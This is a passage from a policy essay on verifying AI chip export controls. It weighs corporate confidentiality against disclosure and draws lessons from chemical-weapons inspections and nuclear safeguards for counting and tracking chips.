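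Samsung and SK hynix had more to lose from disclosure than TSMC because they mainly sell memory. TSMC makes chips to each customer's design, whereas the same memory chip goes into many devices, so buyers can switch suppliers fairly easily. A buyer that knew Samsung's warehouses were full could hold out for a lower price. A person briefed on the matter said that a leak of all the data would "make it really easy for a client to choose one chipmaker over another" (Lee and Yang, 2021, *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data*).

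An analyst in the same article said that giving the United States information about Chinese customers carried a geopolitical risk. People in China also worried that Washington would use the answers from TSMC and others to sanction Chinese firms. Sravan Kundojjala of the research firm Strategy Analytics disagreed, saying in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC’s compliance* that there "isn't much of a threat". BIS later put Sophgo, a Chinese customer of TSMC, on the Entity List, but there is no sign that the 2021 answers played a part.

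### What the companies handed over

By the deadline, every major chipmaker had promised Raimondo that it would comply. Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021) describes TSMC's submission as two restricted documents and one public form. Other companies made similar compromises.

| Company | What it provided | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
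| TSMC | Each chip type's share of production and revenue, plus the two restricted documents | Customer names, and, on the public form, inventories and bottlenecks |
| Samsung | Business data, after talks with the Commerce Department | All customer information |
| SK hynix | Business data, after similar talks | Much of the detail on customers, sales and inventories |
| ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company | A restricted data sheet | Most of the public form, which it left blank |
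| Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry | The industries its customers work in | Customer names, backlogs, product details and the past month's sales |

Outsiders still do not know what the restricted documents contained. The Taipei Times (2021) reported in November that Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, said it would not be appropriate for her ministry to know either. The most striking number in local coverage was TSMC's forecast of $56.6 billion in sales for the year, but it had given investors a similar forecast a month earlier.

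The Commerce Department eventually received more than 150 responses, which its *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* reports as medians and general findings. Buyers' stocks of the hardest-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to fewer than 5 in 2021, and the main bottleneck was a lack of factory capacity. *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices* (Shepardson, 2022) reports that Raimondo found no evidence of hoarding. She also said that a few companies had not supplied what the department needed and that officials would approach them one by one.

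The request worked reasonably well for its purpose, since Commerce could find a bottleneck without knowing any customer's name. But BIS needs names to catch diversion, because it can't tell from a median that a shell company is ordering chips for Huawei. The chipmakers defended their customers' names more firmly than anything else.

### When a contract forbids an answer

Samsung said that its contracts did not allow it to disclose customer information, and Tower cited its non-disclosure agreements. Such contracts usually let a company disclose what the law requires, but the Commerce Department's request was voluntary, so the companies had a good legal reason to refuse. The foundry rule of January 2025, by contrast, requires TSMC to name some of the chip designers it works for, even if its contracts prohibit disclosure.

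Most Malaysian data-centre operators also have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and the ministry that wants their client lists is still waiting for its planned disclosure law. The ministry has reason to be careful, because clients who fear exposure could go elsewhere, and data centres accounted for 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved between January and September 2026, according to The Straits Times. The analyst Royce Tan thinks the risk is concentrated in AI facilities and colocation sites that use American-controlled chips, especially those with Chinese customers. If he is right, the government could collect client names from only those sites.

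### What the law protects

The reports that companies now send BIS have stronger legal protection than the answers they gave in 2021. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, which contains part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, requires BIS to withhold from the public any information obtained through licence applications, investigations or reporting requirements. That should cover both the foundries' quarterly reports and the sellers' monthly ones. The information is exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests, and the Commerce Secretary can release it only after deciding that release is in the national interest.

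The Commerce Department based its 2021 request on an executive order about supply chains, so companies probably had to rely on the Freedom of Information Act's general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information.

Courts upheld this kind of secrecy under an earlier export law. In 1999 the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, asked the Commerce Department for details of every application since 1995 to export goods with both civilian and military uses to five countries, including China. The department provided only totals. The D.C. Circuit sided with the department in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce* (2003), with one judge dissenting, even though the export law had temporarily expired when the group made its request. In an earlier case, decided in 1987, the department had also refused to release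 licence holders' names, arguing that someone could combine them with other available information to learn competitors' secrets, according to the judgment on Justia. Because of this secrecy, outsiders have little chance to check whether BIS grants licences sensibly.

The European Union's founding treaties forbid its officials to disclose business secrets, including information about a company's costs and business relations. The AI Act similarly requires authorities to protect confidential information they receive from AI developers, such as training records. Officials can refuse public requests for EU documents if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The EU publishes data centres' energy and capacity figures only as totals.

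The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It mainly helps companies sue people who steal or misuse such information. A French cloud company could not use the directive to refuse to file a report that another law required.

### How confidential reports get out

The Export Control Reform Act does not allow BIS to withhold information from Congress. The chair or the senior minority member of a relevant committee can ask for licence data, and the full committee can publish it if it decides that secrecy would be against the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence data in October 2021. In the six months from November 2020, BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for suppliers to Huawei and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for suppliers to SMIC, according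 to Malay Mail (2021).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Brings Transparency to Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies* describes its licence data as aggregated, so the release should have done individual suppliers little harm. But totals can mislead readers about how much was actually shipped. When the committee published more figures in 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), which explained that licences generally last four years, that their value is the exporter's own estimate and that many exporters never use the full amount. The $61 billion in licences was therefore not the value of goods that reached Huawei.

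Other government agencies can see the reports. BIS must share relevant information with agencies that enforce export controls and can share it with others case by case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, the earlier export law let the Commerce Department give such information to law enforcement and intelligence agencies without first deciding that sharing it was in the national interest.

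The law is less clear on whether officials can share firms' confidential filings with allied governments. The U.S. Code's *Exemption From Disclosure* section expressly allows them to share confidential filings about American investments abroad with allies for national security. The confidentiality provisions for export controls contain no equivalent permission. They forbid "public disclosure", though one could argue that giving information privately to another government is not public. Malaysia's request for a list of Nvidia's buyers raises this problem. If BIS sent the list, keeping it secret would depend on Malaysian officials and computers.

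Officials also sometimes leak confidential information, and punishing them does not make it secret again. In 2021, a court sentenced a US Treasury employee to six months in prison after she gave a journalist thousands of confidential reports in which banks had flagged suspicious payments.

Hackers have already broken into the agencies that would hold the data. In 2006 attackers working through Chinese servers broke into computers at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had to replace hundreds of machines, although officials said they had found no evidence of stolen data. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email account. A complete chip registry would be a more valuable target than the current monthly reports, because it would show where the large clusters are.

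### Fixing an inventory without publishing it

A company can reduce these risks by giving officials less information that could leak. One way is to publish a cryptographic hash of its inventory, which commits the company to the contents without revealing them. A hash function is a public formula that turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the text changes the string completely. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find two texts that produce the same string.

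Suppose a cloud company has eight servers. It writes an entry for each, giving the serial number, the building and a long random number.

1. The company hashes each entry, which produces eight hashes.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It does the same again to get two, and then one.
3. On 4 January it publishes the final hash and the number of entries.
4. In March an inspector picks entry 5 at random. The company hands over that entry, the hash of entry 6, the combined hash of entries 7 and 8, and the combined hash of entries 1 to 4.
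5. The inspector hashes entry 5, combines the result with the other three hashes in the right order, and checks that the answer matches the one from January. The inspector then goes to see whether the server is there.

The company has revealed one server's details and kept the other seven secret. The random numbers stop a competitor from working out the hidden details by hashing every plausible combination of serial number and building until one matches.

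Suppose the company secretly sold server 3 in February and wants to list another server in its place. The January hash depends on the original entry 3, so the edited list would produce a different hash. The company has to leave the entry alone and hope that the inspector doesn't pick it. If the inspector picks three of the eight entries, the chance of choosing entry 3 is 37.5%.

The method also works for large inventories. With 4,000 entries, the company would have to supply only 12 hashes for each entry it opened, because 12 rounds of pairing can cover up to 4,096 entries.

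A hash cannot show that the cloud company's list was complete, so the inspector still has to compare the list with the server maker's records. The server maker could keep its records private too by publishing a hash of its delivery list. The inspector would pick deliveries at random from that list and ask the cloud company for the matching entries. A missing entry would mean the cloud company's list was incomplete, and neither company would have to show its whole list to anyone.

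Web browsers already rely on this structure to check public logs of websites' security certificates, and some cryptocurrency exchanges use it to let customers confirm that the exchange has counted their deposits. Its use for AI chip inventories is still a proposal.

### Totals, auditors and zero-knowledge proofs

Governments already use aggregated reporting, as the Commerce Department did with its medians in 2022, but it protects secrets poorly when a few firms dominate an industry. If TSMC made 90 of 100 AI chips and Samsung made the other 10, Samsung could subtract its own output from a published total and learn exactly how many TSMC made. Everyone else could guess that TSMC made most of them. Having so few manufacturers makes chips easy to monitor near the factory, but it also makes each firm's output easy to infer from the total. Totals hide individual figures much better when they cover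 hundreds of data centres of similar size.

An independent auditor could examine the confidential details and report only the conclusion. For example, the auditor might read a cloud company's full client list and tell BIS whether restricted-country companies were using more than 12 million TPP. BIS would see the clients' names only if the total was too high. The laboratory tests for H200s bound for China already work this way for chip performance, but BIS does not require outside auditors for client lists. The auditor would need to understand corporate ownership and should not depend on the cloud company for future work. It would also be one more organisation for hackers to attack. Where officials have to visit a site, they can agree limits on what they see, which is known as managed access.

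A zero-knowledge proof could in theory serve the same purpose without showing anyone the list. It is a mathematical method of proving that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The cloud company would publish a hash of its client records, then prove that the restricted-country clients in those records used less than 12 million TPP in total. BIS could check the proof without seeing the clients' names.

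The proof would cover only the contents of the company's records. If the company had recorded a Shanghai group's subsidiary as an independent Singaporean firm, the conclusion would be false even though the arithmetic was correct. Someone would still have to investigate who owned the clients. Some cryptocurrencies have used zero-knowledge proofs for years, but using them to monitor chips is only a proposal.

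Checking what a chip is doing without exposing the developer's work is even harder. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and compare the chip's memory with the work the operator declared. Its enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They estimated in 2024 that one version could be ready in less than two years and added to existing chips. Another option is to repeat part of a declared training run in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". They thought most of the methods they studied were not ready, but that physical inspections could often take their place. Inspectors will usually see more than a developer would like, so until the technology improves, stronger verification will often mean less secrecy.

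### Is secrecy an excuse?

A company that wants to avoid official scrutiny can call almost anything a trade secret. Some of these claims deserve suspicion, because a smuggler and an honest cloud company would give the same reason for withholding a client's name.

The evidence of harm from the 2021 request is mostly predictions, several from unnamed people. None of the companies showed that it had lost a customer because of its answers. But this is only weak evidence that disclosure is harmless, because the companies withheld the information they were most worried about.

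The companies' reasons were also specific enough to take seriously. Customers could use a memory maker's inventory figures in negotiations, and Samsung did have a problem with its contracts. TSMC and ASE were willing to give the government restricted documents, which suggests they objected to publicity at least as much as to the government's questions. Samsung's refusal to name customers even in private is harder to judge, because the company could have been protecting itself from a lawsuit, its Chinese customers from sanctions, or both.

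BIS can protect some trade secrets by not collecting them. It can detect missing chips without knowing prices or yields, and the monthly reports it introduced in November 2026 do not appear to ask for either. It does need customers' names, which a company can reasonably refuse to publish. But if the company also refuses to show them to an independent auditor who is legally bound to secrecy, officials have good reason to suspect that it is hiding something besides a trade secret.

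## What does chemical weapons inspection teach?

Chemical companies also have recipes, customers and production costs to hide, yet international inspectors have been visiting their factories since 1997. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. This treaty between 193 states bans making, holding or using chemical weapons. By 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, and the OPCW now mostly inspects civilian factories.

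Governments can't ban the chemicals used in weapons outright, because industry also uses them. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes, but one reaction turns it into mustard gas. Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. An inspector who finds a tonne of either learns little without knowing what it is for, and the same is true of a room full of H100 chips.

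### Three schedules and a general class

The Convention sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, have little or no peaceful purpose. Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, have some legitimate uses, but industry does not make them in large quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, are common industrial products. A fourth class covers factories that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some of these factories could switch to making weapons.

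A site must declare its work with a chemical if the annual quantity is above one threshold, and the OPCW can inspect the site above a second, usually higher threshold. Both thresholds are higher for less dangerous chemicals. The table combines the treaty's thresholds, taken from *Thresholds* by India's national authority (NACWC) and the UK National Authority's (2025) guidance to companies, with the OPCW's (2025) site counts for 2024.

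| Class | Declare above (a year) | Open to inspection above (a year) | Sites open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g | 100 g | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
| General production | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 |

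Each member state has a national authority that collects declarations from companies and passes them on to The Hague. In the United States, the Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006) require companies to file declarations and admit the inspectors, and the department can obtain a warrant if a company refuses. BIS, which also regulates AI chips, runs this system, so it already has experience collecting another industry's declarations and escorting foreign inspectors around American factories.

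According to the UK government (2016), an inspection is meant to verify the site's declaration and confirm that its work is consistent with the treaty. The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice before inspecting a Schedule 2 site and 120 hours' before a Schedule 3 or general one. Inspectors then tour the plant and read its records. They sometimes take samples, but did so at only six sites in 2024.

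The 200 industry inspections that year covered about 4% of the 5,072 sites open to inspection. The OPCW concentrates on the most dangerous classes, so it visited 39% of the Schedule 1 sites and only 3% of the general ones. At that pace it would need 32 years to reach every general site once. It made 241 inspections a year before the pandemic, and a budget agreed in November 2025 was to restore that number in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*.

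A 3% yearly chance of inspection may be tolerable for a chemical plant that will stand for decades, but it would work badly for AI chips, which last only a few years. At that rate, a site has only about a 14% chance of being inspected within five years, and by then its owner may have scrapped the chips. Inspectors could copy the OPCW's priorities by visiting the largest clusters often and sampling the small ones, but they would need to visit the small ones much more often than the OPCW visits the plants it samples.

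In 2024 the inspectors found mostly bad paperwork. They asked for more information in the declarations after 108 of the 200 inspections, and 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. At three sites the declaration was so wrong that the plant should not have been open to inspection. The OPCW recorded no case in which inspectors failed to determine whether the site was complying. That is reassuring about declared factories, but someone who wanted to make a nerve agent would probably use an undeclared site.

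### Managed access and the Confidentiality Annex

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* allows managed access, or inspection within agreed limits. It lists measures that a country may use when inspectors arrive to investigate a suspected breach:

- It can remove sensitive papers and cover equipment or displays.
- It can log off computers and turn off instruments that show data.
- It can restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the schedules, or what those chemicals break down into.
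- It can let the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them.

A country that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way. If it won't let the whole team into a storeroom, for example, it might offer delivery records or let one inspector look inside.

Most of this would transfer easily to a data centre if the inspector only wanted to count chips. The operator could cover the network diagrams and customers' names, and the inspector could pick racks at random and check the chips in them. Managed access would be much less useful for finding out whether a customer was training a forbidden model. An inspector at a chemical plant can test a sample for sarin without learning the recipe for the company's new medicine, but the evidence of what a data centre's chips are doing is in the computers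 that managed access lets the operator log off.

The treaty's Confidentiality Annex governs how information is handled after an inspection. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the organisation, and a special commission handles disputes. The commission was still meeting in October 2025, when the OPCW's deputy head told it that the rules exist because verification is intrusive, according to the *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025). The organisation itself is not liable if an employee leaks a secret, which would concern a chip company's lawyers.

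A country that declares chemical weapons can keep its name out of public reports. The OPCW lists eight former holders of chemical weapons but identifies one only as "a State Party", because that country asked for secrecy. This allowed the country to declare its weapons and have their destruction verified without publicly admitting it had them, though outsiders widely believe it is South Korea.

### Why the chemical industry supported the treaty

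In the late 1980s, while the treaty was being negotiated, several governments held trial inspections at working chemical plants. Companies could see what inspectors would ask for and which requests put their secrets at risk, and negotiators could change the rules before they became law. Britain also practiced inspections at its own military sites, which helped develop managed access. By the time the US Senate voted on the treaty in April 1997, the main US chemical trade association was lobbying for it.

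The trials made the chemical industry less afraid of inspection, but it also had commercial reasons to support the treaty. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, so American companies expected to lose export sales if the United States stayed out. Companies also wanted to distance themselves from chemical weapons. Trial inspections at a few data centres would be a cheap way to find out which secrets managed access can protect, but they would not by themselves give Nvidia or Amazon a reason to want real inspections.

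### When two declarations do not match

Each year, member states declare how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical they exported to and imported from each other country. The OPCW compares the exporter's declaration with the importer's. For 2023, countries reported 807 transfers above the declaration threshold, and the declarations did not match for 567 of them, or about 70%. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives nearly the same proportion for 2019, 581 of 817.

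Suppose one country declares that it exported 120 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to another, which declares that it imported 70. The 50-tonne difference is above the 30-tonne threshold, so the OPCW asks both countries to explain it. If the importer had declared 95 tonnes, the OPCW would not count the 25-tonne difference as a mismatch. The two totals would be the same whether the missing 50 tonnes arrived in January and so belong to the next year's total, were left out because they were in a mixture that the importer's national law does not cover, or were stolen.

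Most mismatches seem to have ordinary causes. The OPCW (2017) reviewed countries' explanations and found that the most common was differences in how they applied the same decisions at home. According to the WTO, members did not agree on a shared definition of "import" and "export" until 2008, eleven years after the treaty took effect. The definition depends on goods physically crossing a border, and mismatches continued after members adopted it. Secrecy rules also complicate the follow-up, and the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) includes extra guidance on discussing mismatches without breaching the Confidentiality Annex.

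A chip shipment could produce a similar mismatch. Suppose a server maker reports sending 4,000 H200s to an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary in December 2026, and Malaysia already has a law that makes the buyer declare its chips at the end of the year. The buyer declares 3,000. The missing 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, more than the threshold in the remote-access rule. Officials ask both companies for serial numbers and find the following:

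| Servers | Chips | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 375 | 3,000 | The buyer installed and declared them |
| 80 | 640 | They were still in a customs warehouse on 31 December |
| 20 | 160 | The buyer had sent them back for repair |
| 25 | 200 | Nobody has a record of them after the port |

Only the last 200 chips need an investigation. If officials had only totals, they would be in the OPCW's position and would have to ask about all 1,000. They might also miss a loss, because a buyer that had acquired 200 H200s from a reseller could declare 3,200 chips and make the gap look smaller.

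Chips should be easier to reconcile than chemicals, which companies mix, dilute and use up. A server contains a fixed number of chips, and each chip can have its own serial number. But before the first declaration, officials would have to decide whether to count a chip when it leaves the factory, crosses the border or goes into service. If each country decided for itself, the mismatch rate could be similar to the OPCW's, and servers missing because of smuggling would be just one of hundreds of discrepancies.

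The comparison could not happen today because no law requires the buyer in Malaysia to submit a matching declaration. In the Megaspeed case, the public comparison of imports with inventory relied on reporters' access to customs data.

### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. For other sites, the treaty provides challenge inspections, in which one member can demand a search of any place in another member's territory. The accused country has no right to refuse. Only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a vote of three-quarters of its 41 members.

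No country had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference. Inspectors still practise for these inspections.

A government that asks for a challenge inspection may have to reveal how it got its information. It will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused country can demand an inspection in return. The threat of an inspection may deter cheating even if nobody requests one, but it's impossible to tell from the lack of requests whether the threat works or countries have stopped believing in it.

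The timetable would also work poorly for chips. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and it can then take up to 108 hours to let the team inside the site. It does not have to start recording vehicles leaving the site until 12 hours after the team lands. A few lorries could remove enough H100 servers to exceed the remote-access threshold before recording began. The building's power supply and cooling would remain, so the inspectors might still find out that it had housed a large cluster.

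*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes challenge inspections for data centres suspected of exceeding a computing limit, alongside routine audits and customer records. The OPCW's experience is a reason not to rely on challenge inspections. Letting inspectors choose some undeclared sites themselves would help, because no government would have to make an accusation.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

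Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a chemical attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people. It declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which an international mission removed and destroyed. In January 2016 the OPCW confirmed that the entire declared stock was gone.

The declaration itself was false. The OPCW set up a team to check it, and Syria amended it 20 times in response to the team's questions. The amendments added a weapons production plant, four research sites and six chemical agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the team had raised were unresolved, some involving large quantities of agents. Investigators also documented chemical attacks that took place after Syria joined the treaty and blamed several of them on its armed forces.

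Syria's government fell in December 2024, and its successor began to cooperate. In May 2026 the inspectors found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons with the new government's help, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). In August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, and in early November they found what was probably more weapons equipment. The minister for emergencies said that the new government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and opened places that inspectors had been unable to enter.

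The OPCW says Syria's old government "continually, but unsuccessfully" tried to mislead it. The government failed in the sense that inspectors never accepted its declaration as complete. But Syria kept undeclared weapons for more than twelve years after promising to give them up. The inspectors had good evidence that the declaration was wrong, and they still could not find everything missing from it until a government wanted them to. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* claims that the OPCW's system makes it difficult to keep a secret weapons programme without detection. Syria's case supports this claim only if detection means knowing that something is missing.

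The punishment was also mild. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from security agreements, explains that members can restrict or suspend the rights of a country that does not fix a breach. Members took away Syria's vote in April 2021, more than seven years after the false declaration. Syria had its rights back by October 2026, when the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the restoration.

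Syria made its own chemical weapons, so the OPCW had no foreign supplier's list to compare with Syria's declaration. Inspectors who suspected a government of hiding AI chips might do better if TSMC had made the chips, because they could compare the government's declaration with TSMC's deliveries. They could face the same difficulty as the OPCW if the country made its own AI chips.

### Where chips differ from chemicals

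The supply of advanced chips is far more concentrated than the chemical industry. At the end of 2024, 80 countries had a total of 5,502 chemical sites that they had to declare, whereas TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites earlier work by Ramiah and colleagues, who considered the OPCW's control of precursors (the ingredients of chemical weapons) a strong analogy for controlling chips. Chips may be easier to monitor than this analogy suggests, since the OPCW could never count the world's chemicals at a few factories. The 2026 paper also warns that all such comparisons have significant limitations.

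A chemical weapons laboratory can be small, but it leaves traces. In 2018, inspectors at a Syrian research centre detected a Schedule 2 chemical that the government had still not explained six years later. A server leaves no such traces once it is removed from a room. However, a company can claim to have used up ten tonnes of a chemical, whereas a chip still exists after it has trained a model, so inspectors can ask its owner to produce it.

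The schedules change slowly. In 2020, members added chemicals to them for the first time in the treaty's 23 years, after attackers in Britain had used an unlisted Novichok nerve agent. The treaty still prohibited that attack, because it bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. A chip list that changed this slowly would be useless, given that BIS has revised its rules several times since 2022. The general production class is a better model because it covers factories that might be able to make something dangerous, whatever they are making now. BIS's foundry rule similarly presumes that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a controlled AI chip.

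Perhaps the most important difference is in what the rules forbid. A plastics company may make as much phosgene as it likes provided nobody uses it as a weapon, but a hidden stock of artillery shells filled with sarin is illegal whatever its size. No comparable line separates permitted H100s from forbidden ones. American rules depend on where the chips are, who uses them and how many there are, so an inspector may have to prove that a customer used 800 chips rather than 700. An agreement to limit training would be even harder to check. The chemical inspectors' yes-or-no tests would work only for simple questions, such as whether a declared chip is present or whether an undeclared cluster exists.

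The OPCW also has access in China that BIS lacks. In 2024 it carried out its 500th industry inspection in China, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Chinese factories admit its inspectors under the same treaty as American and German factories do. BIS sends its own officials to check goods that the US government does not want China to have, and its remote-access rule leaves out data centres in the United States, so China has much less reason to help. China's record with the OPCW suggests that it can accept intrusive inspections if they are reciprocal, although opening a fertiliser plant to inspectors is a smaller concession than opening a leading AI developer's data centre.

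Near-universal membership doesn't guarantee compliance. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty, yet the British government accuses Russia, a member, of using toxic chemicals against Ukrainian troops. In November 2026, Britain asked other members to support an OPCW investigation to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

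*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would gather most AI chips into monitored buildings, cites as a precedent the 1998 law that applies the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies. The law is a sound domestic precedent because it shows that the United States can require its own companies to admit international inspectors. But Congress passed it to carry out a treaty that the Senate had already approved, with the chemical industry's support. Chip companies have not supported a comparable treaty.

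## What do nuclear safeguards teach?

The OPCW compares two countries' yearly totals and asks about the difference, while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) follow uranium and plutonium through each plant and ask the operator to explain any shortfall. They have done this since 1962. Most of their work is now done under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and agree to these checks, called safeguards. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024.

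### Balancing the books

A nuclear plant keeps accounts much as a bank does. The operator records what comes in and what goes out, and from time to time measures what is actually there. The IAEA (2022) calls the gap between the records and the measurement "material unaccounted for". The formula in its safeguards glossary comes to this:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

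A plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel might start the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receive 8,000 kg, ship 7,900 kg and measure 380 kg at the end. According to its books it should have 400 kg, so 20 kg is unaccounted for.

Whether 20 kg matters depends on how much a bomb needs. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during production. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that critics think a bomb could need between one-half and one-eighth of these amounts.

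The missing 20 kg is therefore two and a half significant quantities, but it may not actually be missing. Plutonium passes through the plant as liquid and powder, and some of it sticks to the pipes. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% when a plant of this kind closes its accounts, which for 8 tonnes is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Because the 1% is a standard deviation, the accounts of a plant that had lost no plutonium would be off by more than 80 kg, in either direction, about one year in three. If inspectors accepted a false alarm one year in twenty, about 260 kg would have to disappear for them to have a 95% chance of detecting the loss from the annual accounts alone.

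The plant could close its accounts every month instead, which would cut the error to roughly 7 kg each time. That would help against a sudden theft, but a patient thief could still take 3 kg a month and have a significant quantity in three months. The IAEA therefore also puts seals on containers and cameras in storage areas, so that inspectors can see whether anyone has touched the material since they last measured it.

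Inspectors also have to detect missing material before somebody turns it into a weapon, which the IAEA calls timely detection. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could make bomb parts from plutonium metal in 7 to 10 days, from used reactor fuel in one to three months, and from low-enriched uranium in three to twelve months. Baker reports that inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

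A state can defeat such a schedule by keeping inspectors out. In July 2025, a month after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2025). By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but the agency's director general said that full inspections had not resumed and that the status of Iran's enriched uranium needed urgent attention (IAEA, 2025). The U.S. government complained that Iran had failed to send the required reports on its stockpiles for more than five months (*U.S. Statement*, 2025).

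### The same formula for chips

If one plant ships 100 kg of uranium powder and the next measures 95 kg, both records may be honest, because the measurements are inexact. Servers can be counted, so if a maker ships 100 and the buyer records receiving 95, either one of the records is wrong or five servers are missing. Reactor fuel also comes in separate pieces, called assemblies, which have serial numbers. The IAEA expects material unaccounted for to be zero at sites that handle only separate items, and it investigates any other figure.

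An invented data centre's accounts for one year could look like this:

| Entry | H100s |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 12,000 |
| Receipts | + 4,000 |
| Shipments, including scrapped chips | − 1,600 |
| Expected stock | 14,400 |
| Closing stock, by count | 14,160 |
| Unaccounted for | 240 |

Measurement error cannot explain 240 missing chips, which would fill 30 servers. With serial numbers, inspectors can also identify which 30 servers to ask about.

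To hide the loss, an operator would have to falsify one of the entries. The IAEA's glossary lists ways of concealing a diversion of nuclear material. Several would work with chips, including leaving deliveries out of the books, borrowing items from another site for the day of the count, and substituting dummies. The operator could also overstate what left. If it recorded 240 working chips as scrapped, the formula would give zero. Baker suggests that inspectors watch old chips being destroyed, or that owners store them until they are obsolete.

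Chip accounts can therefore be exact in a way that plutonium accounts can't, but only if the entries are true. Chip inspectors could spend less effort on measurement than the IAEA does and more on comparing one company's books with another's.

### What would a significant quantity of chips be?

The IAEA bases its safeguards on the amount of nuclear material needed to make one bomb. The nearest equivalent for chips is the number needed for one forbidden training run, which depends on what an agreement forbids.

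Assume that an H100 averages 40% of its top speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Over ninety days, or 7.776 million seconds, it completes:

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 = about 3.076 × 10^21 operations

A training run of 10^25 operations, the size at which a developer must notify the European Commission, would take about 3,300 H100 chips. A run fifty times larger, at 5 × 10^26 operations, would take about 160,000.

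The choice between these figures would largely determine the inspectors' workload. Baker calculates the number of random checks with the same sampling formula used for serial numbers at a single site. The table assumes a 90% chance of detection and a complete list of 20 million H100s, which is close to the latest estimate of the world's stock of AI computing power.

| Size of violation | H100s | Multiple of the US threshold | Checks in each round |
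|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 5 × 10^26 operations | 160,000 | 210 | About 290 |
| Run of 10^25 operations | 3,300 | 4.3 | About 14,000 |
| US remote-access threshold | 760 | 1 | About 61,000 |

Baker assumes a violation that lasts a year, so he needs only one round of checks a year. A 90-day run could finish between annual rounds, so timely detection would require at least four rounds a year. For the 3,300-chip run, that would mean about 56,000 checks a year. This number is large but not absurd, since Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in its physical inventories.

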